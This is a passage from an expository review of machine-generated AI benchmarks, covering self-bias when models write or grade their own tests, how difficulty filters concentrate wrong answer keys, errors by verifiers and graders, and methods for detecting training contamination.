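The three effects add up to more than the total self-bias, so they must overlap. Wrong keys account for 67% of the sum in maths and 80% in language understanding. A wrong key can favour the model that wrote it. Suppose a model writes the Harwick question from memory and wrongly recalls that the library building opened in 1917. It sets the key to 1917, gives the same answer when tested and gets the point, while models that correctly answer 1911 are marked wrong.

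The paper proposes four remedies. The generators combine their lists of topics before writing, reword one another's questions, and look at one another's answers before deciding each correct answer. A program then merges the benchmarks, giving more weight to those on which the models' scores correlate well with their scores on the merged set. Together, these steps reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but used about 30% more tokens.

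Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging the benchmarks. In maths, the first three remedies lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the benchmarks with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it further to 0.014. Using more generators also helped. With equal weights, self-bias was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven. *YourBench* already uses several generators, so it probably gets much of this benefit.

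But merging mostly spreads the errors across the generators and removes few of them. Before the generators compared answers, o3-mini rated 87.7% of the maths answer keys correct, and afterwards it rated 89.2% correct. About one key in nine was still wrong in a benchmark with almost no self-bias. No single generator gains much from these errors, but a model that answers those questions correctly still loses points on them.

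### Writing the test and judging the answers

A model that judges open-ended answers can also favour its own. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, separated this effect from the effect of writing the test. Its main task was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little text for models to learn from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated every text.

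An independent program scored the translations in one version, and the model that wrote the texts scored them in the other. The study defines self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means that the model placed higher on its own test than it did on average on the others.

| Model | Writes the texts | Writes and judges |
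|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

On average, a model gained about 0.15 of a rank when it wrote the texts and 0.37 when it also judged. Judging therefore added about 0.22, ranging from 0.06 for GPT-4.1 to 0.46 for Claude. Every model ranked itself first when it had both roles. Xu and colleagues also found self-bias when the models only judged translations of human-written texts.

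The advantage models have in translating texts they wrote seems to come from repetitive texts. In Bemba and Aymara, all three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. Gemini did worst, heavily repeating four-word sequences in 22.3% of its texts. Models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the advantage, though the amount differed by model.

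Self-bias should be weaker in questions generated from English web pages, since models write much more varied English than Bemba. The study can't confirm this for translation, because all three models score almost perfectly on widely used languages, which makes any bias hard to see. It also found self-bias in open-ended chat tasks.

### A benchmark that showed no preference

Qwen-Plus wrote all the questions in *IndustrialKnowEval*, and several of the models tested were also Qwen models. To find out whether this gave the Qwen models an advantage, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write questions from 100 of the same source texts, using the same instructions. They compared 12 models on 300 questions from each generator. All were choice questions with a fixed answer key, so no model had to judge the answers.

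The two Qwen models scored 2.2 percentage points lower on the Qwen-written questions than on the Claude-written ones, while the other ten models scored 0.5 points higher. The difference between these two changes is −2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.1. Self-bias would make this number positive, but the interval includes zero, so the test detected no preference either way.

The rankings from the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.79, but the interval was wide (0.37 to 0.91). GPT-6-sol came first and Llama-3.1-8B last on both sets, while several models in the middle changed places.

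Wang and colleagues also used the benchmark's open-ended questions to test for bias in judging. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen-Plus rated answers from Qwen models only 0.001 higher than GPT-6-sol did. But GPT-6-sol's score relative to two older GPT models was 0.199 higher when it judged the answers itself than when Qwen-Plus did. That could be self-bias, but Qwen-Plus may instead have underrated GPT-6-sol, since GPT-6-sol followed the experts' ranking of 50 answers more closely than Qwen-Plus did.

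### Why the results differ

The test's small size doesn't fully explain why *IndustrialKnowEval* showed no effect. The 12 models averaged about 75% on the Qwen-written questions. At that level, a self-bias of 0.058, the average in language understanding, would be an advantage of about 4 percentage points, but the upper end of the interval is only 1.1 points.

That interval accounts for the choice of source texts but not the choice of models. Only two of the models were from Qwen, and one of them, Qwen3-14B, hadn't written any of the questions. For Qwen-Plus alone, the interval for the difference between the two sets reaches 5.7 points, so the generator could still have a 4-point advantage. The version of Qwen-Plus used in the main evaluation was no longer available, so the team tested a later one.

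The source texts are probably a larger part of the explanation. The generators in *SILENCER* had no documents and worked out the answer keys themselves, so they could repeat the same mistakes when tested. Qwen-Plus took its answers from a passage, which it could misread, but it had no particular reason to make the same mistake later when answering without the passage.

If the source texts removed all the bias caused by wrong keys, only the effects of topic and style would remain. In language understanding, these add up to about 0.014, or roughly 1 percentage point on *IndustrialKnowEval*. An advantage that small is within the interval, so the two results are compatible.

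The models in the translation study wrote in languages they handled poorly, and much of the bias came from judging, which a fixed answer key avoids. The generator therefore probably has only a small advantage on questions written from web documents and scored against a key. This advantage is more of a concern when the generator writes the key from memory or also grades the answers.

*IndustrialKnowEval*'s comparison included no Claude models, so it can't show whether the Claude-written questions favoured them. A builder could test for this more thoroughly by having generators from two model families write questions from the same documents, then testing models from both families.

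### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

A difficulty filter discards items that chosen models answer correctly. The argument for filtering is that a question every model gets right costs money to run but doesn't help to compare them. Filtering also leaves future models more room to improve their scores once most models can answer most of a benchmark's questions.

However, as with *DRBENCHER*'s cascade, a wrong key can help an item pass. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 5% of them with wrong keys. The filter keeps 95% of the items with wrong keys, because models rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, and 20% of the sound ones:

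| | Wrong key | Sound | Total | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| After filtering | 47.5 | 190 | 237.5 | 20% |

The filter has quadrupled the error rate by removing many sound items, even though it added no errors. A perfect model would now score only about 80%, and the missing 20% would look like room for improvement.

The general formula is

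θ = π × c / f,

where π is the share of wrong keys before filtering, c is the share of wrong-key items that survive, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong keys among the survivors. In the example, 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.2375 = 0.20. If a stricter filter kept only 5% of the sound items and still kept 95% of the others, half the survivors would have wrong keys.

A mild difficulty filter does little harm. *SimpleQA Verified* dropped only the easiest 73 of its remaining 1,073 questions, which could have raised a 3% error rate to at most 3.2%.

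Checking the keys before filtering helps, but the check has to be thorough. If the builder in the example first removes four-fifths of the wrong keys, the error rate falls to 1%, but the filter then raises it to 4.6%, almost its original level. Checking after filtering takes less work, because fewer than 240 of the 1,000 items remain.

### What filters have kept in practice

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs. Ten annotators answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Because people wrote the questions, the study provides indirect evidence about machine-written questions based on web facts.

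Under a strict threshold, Guo counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten annotators gave it. By this measure, 13% of all questions had disputed answers, compared with 53% of the questions that all six tested models failed. Under a looser threshold of fewer than five annotators, the shares were 19% and 66%.

Every model failed the same 13.4% of the questions. With the strict figures, the formula gives a survival rate of about 55% for disputed questions and 7% for the rest. Disputed questions were therefore between seven and eight times as likely to survive, a larger ratio than in the invented example.

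A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. The official answer to "What is this man doing?" is "dissecting worm", which two annotators gave. Others wrote "examining", "science" or "fixing something". One model answered "Examining specimen", which seems reasonable but doesn't match the official answer. The question is open-ended but has only one accepted answer, and machine-written items can have the same fault.

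Guo also tried a more lenient rule than exact matching, under which a model fails only if fewer than three annotators gave its answer. Under that rule, 77% of the questions that every model failed were disputed by the looser definition, so exact matching doesn't explain the result. The filter also removed yes/no questions, which are rarely disputed, but that isn't the only reason the share of disputed questions rose. Among questions with a number as the answer, the share rose from 20% to 52%.

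ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, provides evidence about actual errors because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, rising to 28% among the images that a single classifier got wrong and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of this last group were correctly labelled pictures of one object that no model recognised, which is the kind of image a difficulty filter is meant to find.

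A filtered benchmark can still be sound if people review it afterwards. AdVQA kept questions that had fooled a model, yet it had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%), though Guo had expected more. AdVQA's builders had asked further annotators whether each question was valid and removed those that failed. Guo suggested that this review explained the lower rate, but only after seeing the result. The two sets also used different images, so the review may not be the whole reason.

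Guo also tested whether verified items remain hard. He took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that two relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Models that were not used in the filter scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 verified ones, compared with 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

### Keeping the filtered questions apart

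*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows how a builder can limit a filter's effect on the main score. The benchmark tests web searches about Korean subjects. It has 300 questions that people wrote and checked, and a separate synthetic split of 100 questions that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from Korean web pages.

Each synthetic question had to pass three tests:

1. The answer must not appear directly in the results of several web searches.
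2. A model that has the source page must be able to find the answer there.
3. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-flash-preview, which can search the web but don't have the page, must both fail.

If a question failed a test, Claude revised it and tried again, for up to four rounds. Of 268 candidates, 100 passed (37.3%).

The second test should remove many wrong answer keys before the difficulty filter can increase their share of the benchmark. It is more useful in this order than it would be in a benchmark with no filter. The test can't detect an error on the source page or a second correct answer elsewhere on the web. Repeated revision can also make a question harder for models by making it less clear.

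Lee and colleagues report the synthetic score separately from the score on the 300 checked questions. They give no synthetic score for GPT-5.4-mini because the split was designed to include only questions it had failed. It might get a few right by luck on a second try, but its score still wouldn't be comparable with the others.

Leaving out the filter model may not be enough, because related models can share its weaknesses. GPT-5.5 scored 45.7% on the checked questions and 26% on the synthetic ones, and its lead over the next-best model shrank from 15 points to 4. Some of this may be due to its relation to GPT-5.4-mini. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 also dropped, by 8 and nearly 12 points. The synthetic questions also include far more on science and technology and far less on entertainment. These results can't show how much each factor contributed, which is another reason to report the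 two scores separately.

The filtered synthetic questions were not harder for people than the questions in the checked set. Four Korean speakers had 30 minutes for each question they attempted and could use search engines but not language models. They solved 8 of 30 synthetic questions and 1 of 30 checked questions, while GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the same synthetic questions and 15 of the checked ones. The samples are small, but they suggest the filter selected questions that exposed particular models' weaknesses more than questions that were hard in general.

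## Whether a failed check is the fault of the question, the checker or the grader

A check can itself be wrong, as when SimpleQA's grader rejected 15 correct answers. Yet builders tend to blame the generator when a verifier rejects an item, and readers usually blame the tested model when a grader rejects a response. A builder who trusts every rejection will discard sound questions or, worse, change answer keys that were right.

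### Verifiers that reject correct claims

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, counted a verifier's false alarms. They studied a model's answers, not a benchmark's keys, but the check was the same kind. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into single claims, compared each claim with five passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, and classed it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The team tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times. Altogether the verifier refuted claims 606 times, and the team reviewed every case:

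| Class | Refutations | Distinct claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 59 | The claim contradicts the guideline |
| Verifier error | 235 | 75 | The claim agrees with the guideline |
| Cross-source | 50 | 18 | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it |
| Version mismatch | 37 | 8 | The claim follows a different edition of the guideline |

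Only 47% of the refutations were therefore real hallucinations. The share drops to 37% if each distinct claim is counted once, because the verifier refuted the real errors more often across the repeated runs. The last two classes are not exactly anyone's mistake. A benchmark builder could deal with them by adding a source or naming the edition in the question.

The number of verifier errors is less certain than the number of hallucinations. A practising physician reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the team had first classed as hallucinations, confirmed 59 and moved three to the cross-source class. This review could lower the number of hallucinations but not raise it. The team also gave GPT-5.4 the same passages, and it too refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the team had attributed to verifier error. If the models were right about all 113, the share of refutations that were real hallucinations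 would rise to 66%, still leaving about a third with other causes.

Requiring both models to refute a claim would have helped somewhat. Of the 383 claims that both refuted, 61% were real hallucinations, but this rule would have missed 50 of the 284 real hallucinations.

False alarms did the most damage when the system acted on them. It had GPT-5.4 rewrite each refuted claim, and the rewrites introduced errors into 15 of the 75 distinct claims the verifier had wrongly refuted. A benchmark builder who lets a verifier automatically rewrite answer keys runs the same risk.

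### Disputes in which the label is usually at fault

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found the opposite balance. They collected 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks that test verifiers. Each item has a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four strong models judged every item, and the team selected those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three judge models then read the dissenting model's reasoning, and the team kept only the disputes in which all three approved it.

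That left 344 disputes for people to settle. Two annotators read each one, and the team reviewed many of the cases where they disagreed. They found that 159 items were ambiguous, 117 had wrong labels, and 68 were model errors. Model errors therefore accounted for 20% of the disputes, about half the share of verifier errors in the cardiology study.

Much of this difference probably comes from the screening. Seo and colleagues used stronger models and removed badly argued objections before counting, while the cardiology team counted every refutation by a small, cheap model. The annotators also read the models' reasoning before deciding, which may have persuaded them in some doubtful cases.

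In one ambiguous item, a statement about the "Red Devils" comes with a document that refers only to "United". A model treated both as names for Manchester United and judged the statement supported. A person who didn't know the nickname could reasonably disagree. More than a third of the ambiguous items were instead ambiguous mainly because the document gave incomplete or indirect information.

These faults can also lead a builder to choose the wrong verifier. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second of nine on the original items but fifth after the team corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items. The correction may slightly favour large general models, because models of that kind were used to select the labels for review. The team excluded the four models used for this from the ranking, but related models may still benefit.

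### Errors that verifiers miss

A verifier can also pass a bad item. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) generated medical questions and answers to train models, not to test them. A clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version and rejected ten. Two judge models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, checked the same items. Each detected only three of the six factual errors the clinician had marked, and one of the four hallucinations. With so few errors, the true detection rate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for three out of six is 19% to 81%.

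A broader screen flagged any item that a judge rated negatively on at least one of five criteria, such as safety or clarity. It caught more of the ten items that the clinician had rejected, nine with Gemini as the judge and eight with Gemma. But Gemini also flagged 17 of the 50 items that the clinician had accepted, and Gemma flagged 11, so only 35% of Gemini's flags and 42% of Gemma's were on rejected items.

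A builder who uses such a screen to estimate how many errors a larger collection contains needs to measure the verifier's mistakes again if the items have changed substantially. Before sampling the final collection, the team had repaired some of the faults and added questions from existing medical datasets. Gemini flagged 12.2% of the sampled items and Gemma 9.7%. These figures are lower than the judges' false alarm rates on the 50 accepted items (34% and 22%), so those rates clearly don't apply to the new material.

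The cardiology team estimated how many errors the check had missed by having the physician judge 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The physician found five errors. The sample deliberately included 11 claims that the second model had disputed, and three of the errors were among them. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

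An error rate of 3.2% is low, but the verifier had accepted 14,274 claims, so about 450 of them would be wrong, more than the 284 hallucinations it caught. The interval for that estimate runs from 95 to 963, so the verifier may instead have caught most of the errors. The five mistakes were all small, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170.

Disagreement between the two models was a useful sign of error. The physician found errors in 27% of the accepted claims that the second model disputed, but in only 2% of the others. A benchmark builder with little time for review could start with the disputed claims.

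### When the audit's instructions are wrong

An audit's instructions can also cause failures. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from ten people's long conversations with an AI companion. One part has 1,533 items, each pairing a message with a reference reply and the earlier messages that the reply depends on. Models produced most of these labels, and a separate model audited them.

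The first audit instructions wrongly described the correct reply to a conversation's opening message and didn't explain how to treat evidence from the companion's own messages. Using these instructions, the auditor reported major problems in 952 items. After the team corrected the instructions and repeated the audit, the number fell by a third, to 633, almost entirely because of the correction.

Most of the problems that disappeared were about the wording of the recorded reasoning, which doesn't affect a score. The number of items with a flag the team considered material fell only from 459 to 443, and the two audits agreed on this flag for 94% of items. A builder who looked only at the number of major problems would have thought the benchmark much worse than it was.

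People then checked a selection of the flagged items against the conversations and confirmed defects in half to three-quarters of them, depending on the type of item. They also read 119 unflagged items and found no defects in the reply or its evidence, so the auditor probably missed defects in at most about 2.5% of such items. Unlike the judges in *MeditronFO*, this auditor raised many false alarms but missed few defects. Its flags were therefore useful for choosing which items people should read, but not for counting errors.

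The team also misread one of its own audits at first. For a separate set of written questions, it counted every proposed change of category as a defect, which gave a defect rate of 44.1%. But it is often debatable whether a question is about a preference or an opinion, and choosing the other category doesn't make the answer wrong. The team later reported these disagreements separately.

### Correcting for a judge that marks hard questions down

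A judge model's mistakes may also follow a pattern. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for one while developing BenchMaker, a system that generates benchmarks from a short description. They had OpenAI's o3-mini score the answer keys in MATH, a human-made set of maths problems, from 0 to 1. They assumed the keys were correct, so an unbiased judge's scores should not have depended on the type of problem.

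o3-mini gave lower scores to harder problems, longer problems, and problems where it explained its verdict at greater length. The correlations were statistically significant but weak, none stronger than −0.11. When the team controlled for the length of the explanation, the other two effects were no longer significant. The team suggests that harder problems lead to longer analyses, which give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

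This matters for comparing benchmarks, because one with harder questions would appear to have worse keys. BenchMaker's developers correct for it with a multiple regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once:

sᵢ = βᵢ + λ × Lᵢ + ε,

where sᵢ is the judge's average score for the keys written by generator i, Lᵢ is the length of the judge's explanations, and λ is the effect of length on the score. The corrected score is βᵢ, and ε is an offset that sets the human-made benchmark's corrected score to 1.

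Suppose the judge gives benchmark A an average score of 0.90 with explanations of 300 words, and benchmark B a score of 0.94 with explanations of 200 words. If each extra word lowers the score by 0.0003, A would have scored 0.93 with explanations as short as B's. Length would then account for three-quarters of the gap.

The correction could also hide real errors. A judge may write a long explanation because the key is wrong and it has to work out why. The length would then be partly evidence against the key, and the regression would remove that evidence. The test on MATH can't show whether this happens, since the team assumed all its keys were correct.

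The regression also corrects only the average for a benchmark, so a builder can't use it to decide which rejections to ignore. When Yuan and colleagues reviewed 80 generated items by hand, they found three with wrong answer keys and three with confusing questions. The judge caught only three of those six and wrongly flagged two others.

### Testing the grader with repeated grades

*SimpleQA Verified* investigated when a grader is unreliable by having the original SimpleQA grader mark each response from several models ten times. The grader ran at a temperature of 2.0, a high setting that makes a model's output more random. A response that clearly deserves one grade should still get it almost every time. The researchers then read the responses whose ten grades disagreed most.

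They found four kinds of response that confused the grader:

- A correct answer with extra information. One question is about who governed Assam from February to May 1949. The response names the right man, Sri Prakasa, but adds that he served until May 1950.
- A number close to the key. The key for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour is 200, and the response gives 180.
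- A response that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find, as when a model could not find a Colombian footballer.
- A hedged refusal, such as a response that a television series never gives the exact number of years a character worked in his department.

For the first two kinds, the grader was inconsistent about whether the answer was correct, and for the other two, about whether the model had attempted the question. Whether a question counts as attempted also affects the score, because the benchmark includes a measure of accuracy on attempted questions alone.

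The team revised the grader's instructions, which grew from 963 words to 1,124. They replaced a general rule about significant figures with the acceptable ranges written into the numeric keys, and told the grader to consider only the part of a response that directly answers the question. A response that lists several candidates now counts as an attempt only if it settles on one of them, so a model can't gain by listing guesses. They also added more examples of how models decline to answer.

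Some of these changes make the grading more consistent without making it more lenient. For example, 180 stars would still be wrong under the margin of about 1% that the team generally used for numbers of this size. The rule about direct answers is more lenient, because a false detail elsewhere in a response no longer matters unless it contradicts the answer key. That suits a test of whether a model knows one fact, but Valjakka and colleagues asked for a stricter standard of factual correctness, under which a false added detail makes the response fail.

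Repeated grading finds only the responses that a grader grades inconsistently. It misses a correct response that the grader rejects ten times out of ten, so a builder should also read a few responses that the grader rejected every time.

### Many failures with one cause

When many items fail, a builder can learn more by comparing the failures than by judging each one alone. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming tasks for training models. They had models write several solutions to each task, ran the solutions on generated inputs, and used the most common output as the answer key.

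People reviewed 150 of the tasks and found the expected outputs correct for 87.3%. Underspecified tasks caused 94% of the incorrect outputs. They asked for a function without saying what the program should read or print, and the expected output in their tests was empty. The solutions presumably defined the function and printed nothing, so their outputs were all empty and a larger vote wouldn't have helped.

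The team added a simple filter that rejects tests with this fault. If the fault also accounts for 94% of the affected tasks, the filter would reduce their share from 12.7% to about 1%. Only a second review could confirm that estimate, but a rule is more effective here than checking tasks one by one.

*RealCompanion*'s written questions also shared a fault. The auditing model found defects in 51.3% of them, and the team traced the problem to a late rewrite of the conversations that had accidentally changed some facts. Questions written before the rewrite kept the old facts, so one might refer to Tuesday when the message it cites refers to Wednesday. Repairing the wording lowered the defect rate to 39.2%, and replacing questions that still failed lowered it to 28.8%. The rate was 10.2% among the replacements and 31.7% among the questions the team had left alone. These are the auditing model's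 counts, so some of the remaining defects may be false alarms.

The same fault had made a keyword search look worse than it was. On average, its first five results had included 36% of the messages needed to answer a question. After the repairs, they included 48%. Behnam and colleagues hadn't changed the search method, but the repaired questions shared more words with the messages they were about.

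Builders can also be too quick to blame the question when a strong model can't answer it. Wu and colleagues discarded about 37% of their tasks because GPT-5 failed every test on them, assuming that such tasks were probably ambiguous or incomplete. But a correct program also fails every test if all the expected outputs are wrong. In that case, a builder could keep the task and replace the tests.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a similar rule, dropping multiple-choice questions when the model gpt-oss-120b never chose the labelled answer in eight attempts. This happened for 8.4% of the questions with human-written labels, compared with 5.6% for another model, Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen must therefore have chosen the labelled answer at least once on at least a third of the questions that gpt-oss-120b missed. Qwen may have guessed some of them, but many of the dropped questions were probably sound.

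### Diagnosing one disputed item

The order of the checks matters, because regrading a response is pointless if the answer key is wrong. The following example is invented. An item asks on what date a footbridge in Sydney opened, and the key is 3 May 2025. A tested model responds that it opened on 4 May 2025, "two weeks late", and the grader marks this wrong. A verifier also rejects the key. A builder could settle the dispute in five steps:

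1. **Reread the source.** The builder opens the original web page, not the text that the generator received. The page is a news story from 9 a.m. on 4 May, and it reports that the bridge opened "this morning". The program that extracted the text had converted the time of publication to Greenwich time, which was still 3 May. The verifier was right, and the generator had correctly used the wrong date it was given.
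2. **Answer the question without seeing the key.** A second person reads the question and the page and answers 4 May. This confirms the new key and also tests the wording. If the page had given separate dates for the ceremony and the opening to the public, this person might have chosen the other one or asked which was meant.
3. **Regrade the response.** The builder changes the key to 4 May and has the grader mark the response ten times. It accepts the response six times and rejects it four times, because the key doesn't mention a delay. The grader therefore has a fault of its own, which the wrong key had hidden. The builder tells it to judge only the date.
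4. **Repair the shared cause.** Any story that a Sydney site published in the early morning could have the same fault. The builder corrects the time conversion and finds every item whose key depends on a publication date, including items that the verifier passed.
5. **Rerun the checks.** The builder extracts those pages again, recomputes the keys and repeats the verification. Because the grader's instructions have changed, the builder also regrades every tested model's responses to the whole benchmark, not just the response that started the dispute. Finally, someone reads a random sample of items that passed, in case the repair has introduced a new error or the verifier has missed an old one.

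## Whether a new question about an old web page escapes training contamination

A tested model may have learned the answer to a new machine-written question before it was written, because most of the pages used to write such questions are old. Wikipedia articles, textbooks and technical standards have been public for years, and developers have probably trained models on many of them.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes FLAME, a system that generates multiple-choice questions from textbooks. Its builders argue that a model can't easily have memorised a question that didn't exist during its training, even if it was trained on the book. They also deleted the end-of-chapter exercises before giving the generator the text, so that it couldn't copy them.

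By contrast, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* argues that rewording a question gives little protection against contamination, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions in the training data can also reveal the answer.

A tested model can't have memorized a newly written question, but it may have memorized the fact the question asks about. A generated question may also not be new. The generator was trained on much of the same web text as the tested models, so it can reproduce an old exam question from that text even when the source chapter contains no exercises.

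Scores alone don't show whether new questions about an old page escape contamination. *YourBench* rebuilt parts of MMLU from Wikipedia pages and calls the new tests contamination-resistant. Eight models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, and their ranking stayed the same. Models that had memorised MMLU would score lower on a replacement, but so would models that found the new questions harder.

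### Recall, reasoning and reading

Suppose a generated question is meant to test whether a model can combine two facts: the Harwick library was founded in 1874, and its present building opened in 1911. The question is how many years passed between the two events. If a page in the training data includes the 37-year gap, a model can answer without combining the dates, and its score would overstate its reasoning.

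If the question asks only for the year the building opened, it tests stored knowledge, so training on the page is harmless or even intended. Training on the question and its answer is still a problem, because a model may have memorised them without learning anything else about Harwick. Its score would then overstate how many similar facts it can recall.

In a reading test, the model receives the page along with the question. If the model saw the page during training, it may answer from memory instead of reading, which can inflate its score even when the question is new.

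FLAME's questions mainly test reasoning. Its generator first builds a chain of steps, each applying a concept from the chapter, and then writes a question whose solution follows the chain. A model trained on the chapter has seen the method but still has to apply it to a new case. Training on the source should therefore inflate scores less than it would for a reasoning question whose result someone has already published.

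### Guessing a hidden option

FLAME's builders looked for memorised items with a test called Testset Slot Guessing:

1. They keep only questions whose options are numbers, mathematical expressions or at most five words long.
2. They pick one of the wrong options at random and hide it.
3. They show the model the question and the options that come before the hidden one.
4. They ask it to guess the hidden option and count only exact matches.

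A wrong option is usually hard to deduce from the question, so a model that reproduces it exactly has probably seen the item. FLAME's builders tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 this way. All three reproduced far fewer wrong options on FLAME's questions than on the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro and on two finance benchmarks, xFinBench and BizBench.

A model can sometimes guess a missing answer option correctly without having memorized the question. If the first three options are 10, 20 and 30, for example, the fourth is probably 40. The builders suggest that such patterns explain the few correct guesses on their own questions, and the older benchmarks may contain more of these patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote FLAME's questions, so it might generate some of the same wrong options again without having memorized them.

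The comparison is reasonable evidence that models have seen parts of the older benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about whether they have seen the textbooks. FLAME's wrong options were not in the books, so even a model that had memorized the books could not recall them. A low success rate at guessing those options therefore can't show that a model hasn't learned the answers.

### Counting shared word sequences

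Another test compares the wording of a model's response with the source. A program splits the response into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and counts how many also appear in the source. High overlap suggests that the model is reproducing the text from memory.

For *IndustrialKnowEval*, whose source documents are all public, Wang and colleagues compared 188,719 open-ended responses from 18 models with the passages behind the questions. They looked for shared sequences of five words in English or eight characters in Chinese. They left out any sequence that also appeared in the question, since a model can copy those from the question without having seen the source.

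| Text compared with the source passage | Average share of sequences found there |
|---|---|
| Models' responses | 0.09% |
| Reference answers written from the passage | 9.6% |

The responses' overlap with the passage behind a different question was below 0.001%. Only 100 responses reached 10% overlap with their own source passage, three reached 25% and none reached 50%. Counting shorter sequences of three words or four characters raised the average overlap with the source passage to 0.72%, compared with 0.05% for another question's passage.

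The models were clearly not reproducing their sources word for word. Their answers still overlapped with the sources at least 90 times more than with an unrelated passage, but this doesn't prove that the models were trained on those sources, because a good answer shares technical phrases with any text on the same subject.

Low overlap doesn't prove that the model never saw the page either. Suppose the Harwick page reads "The present building opened in 1911" and a model answers "The present building opened its doors in 1911". None of the answer's four five-word sequences occurs on the page, so the overlap is zero, even though the model may have learned the date there.

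Wang and colleagues also measured overlap only on the open-ended questions, which make up about a quarter of the benchmark. The rest are choice questions, including those that ask for a specific value from the source. Memory probably helps most with these, but a one-letter response has no word sequences to compare.

### Checking the least likely words

Min-K% measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a probability based on the ones before it. An unfamiliar text usually has a few tokens with very low probability, such as an unusual name or date. If the model has memorised the text, even those tokens should be fairly predictable.

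The method takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

score = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where E is the set of selected tokens, |E| is their number, and xᵢ is the token at position i. A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text.

In an invented example, a model reads a six-token sentence about the library, and the builder averages the natural log probabilities of the least likely third, which is two tokens. If those tokens have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, the score is −2.65. If they have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, it is −5.76. A real test would use a much longer passage, because one rare name can dominate the score of a short one.

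The builder can apply the method to the source page as well as the question, so it is more relevant to this dispute than guessing hidden options. A high score can be a false alarm, since a model finds standard legal phrases predictable even in a contract it has never seen. A low score means the model hasn't memorised the wording, but it may have learned the fact from the same page or another one.

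To choose a threshold, the builder also needs comparison texts that the model has certainly not seen. If the builder uses recent text, the test may detect the age of a text instead of whether the model trained on it, because recent text mentions new people and events. The method also requires the probability of every token in the text, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

### Searching the web for the question

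A builder who can't inspect the training data can search the web instead. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, describe a tool that sends each question and its correct answer to a search engine. A language model then reads the results and chooses one of four match types:

| Match type | What the results contain | Harwick example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The question with its correct answer | A quiz page with the question and "1911" |
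| Question match | The question without its correct answer | A quiz page with no answers |
| Partial match | Information from which someone could work out the answer | The town's own page about the library |
| No match | Nothing that helps | Pages about other libraries |

The tool does not count an item as contaminated if the results contain only the knowledge behind it, since that knowledge would not lead a model to memorise the exact item. A sentence in the paper's appendix gives nearly the opposite rule, apparently by mistake. The definition therefore supports the position of FLAME's builders. A question written from a web page should always be at least a partial match while that page is online, but the tool will not flag it for that alone.

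For a generated benchmark, the search is most useful for catching questions that the generator has reproduced from its training data. An exact match can also mean that someone has copied the benchmark onto another site.

But the search misses many copies. Balepur and colleagues had people look for 229 questions on four search engines. The best version of the tool, which used Google and GPT-5, agreed with them on 71% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.44. When it flagged a question, it was right 86% of the time, but judging by its scores, it found only about 56% of the questions that people had found. The team attributes this partly to Google's programming interface, which returns fewer pages than the public search engine. A negative result is therefore weak evidence even that the question isn't online.

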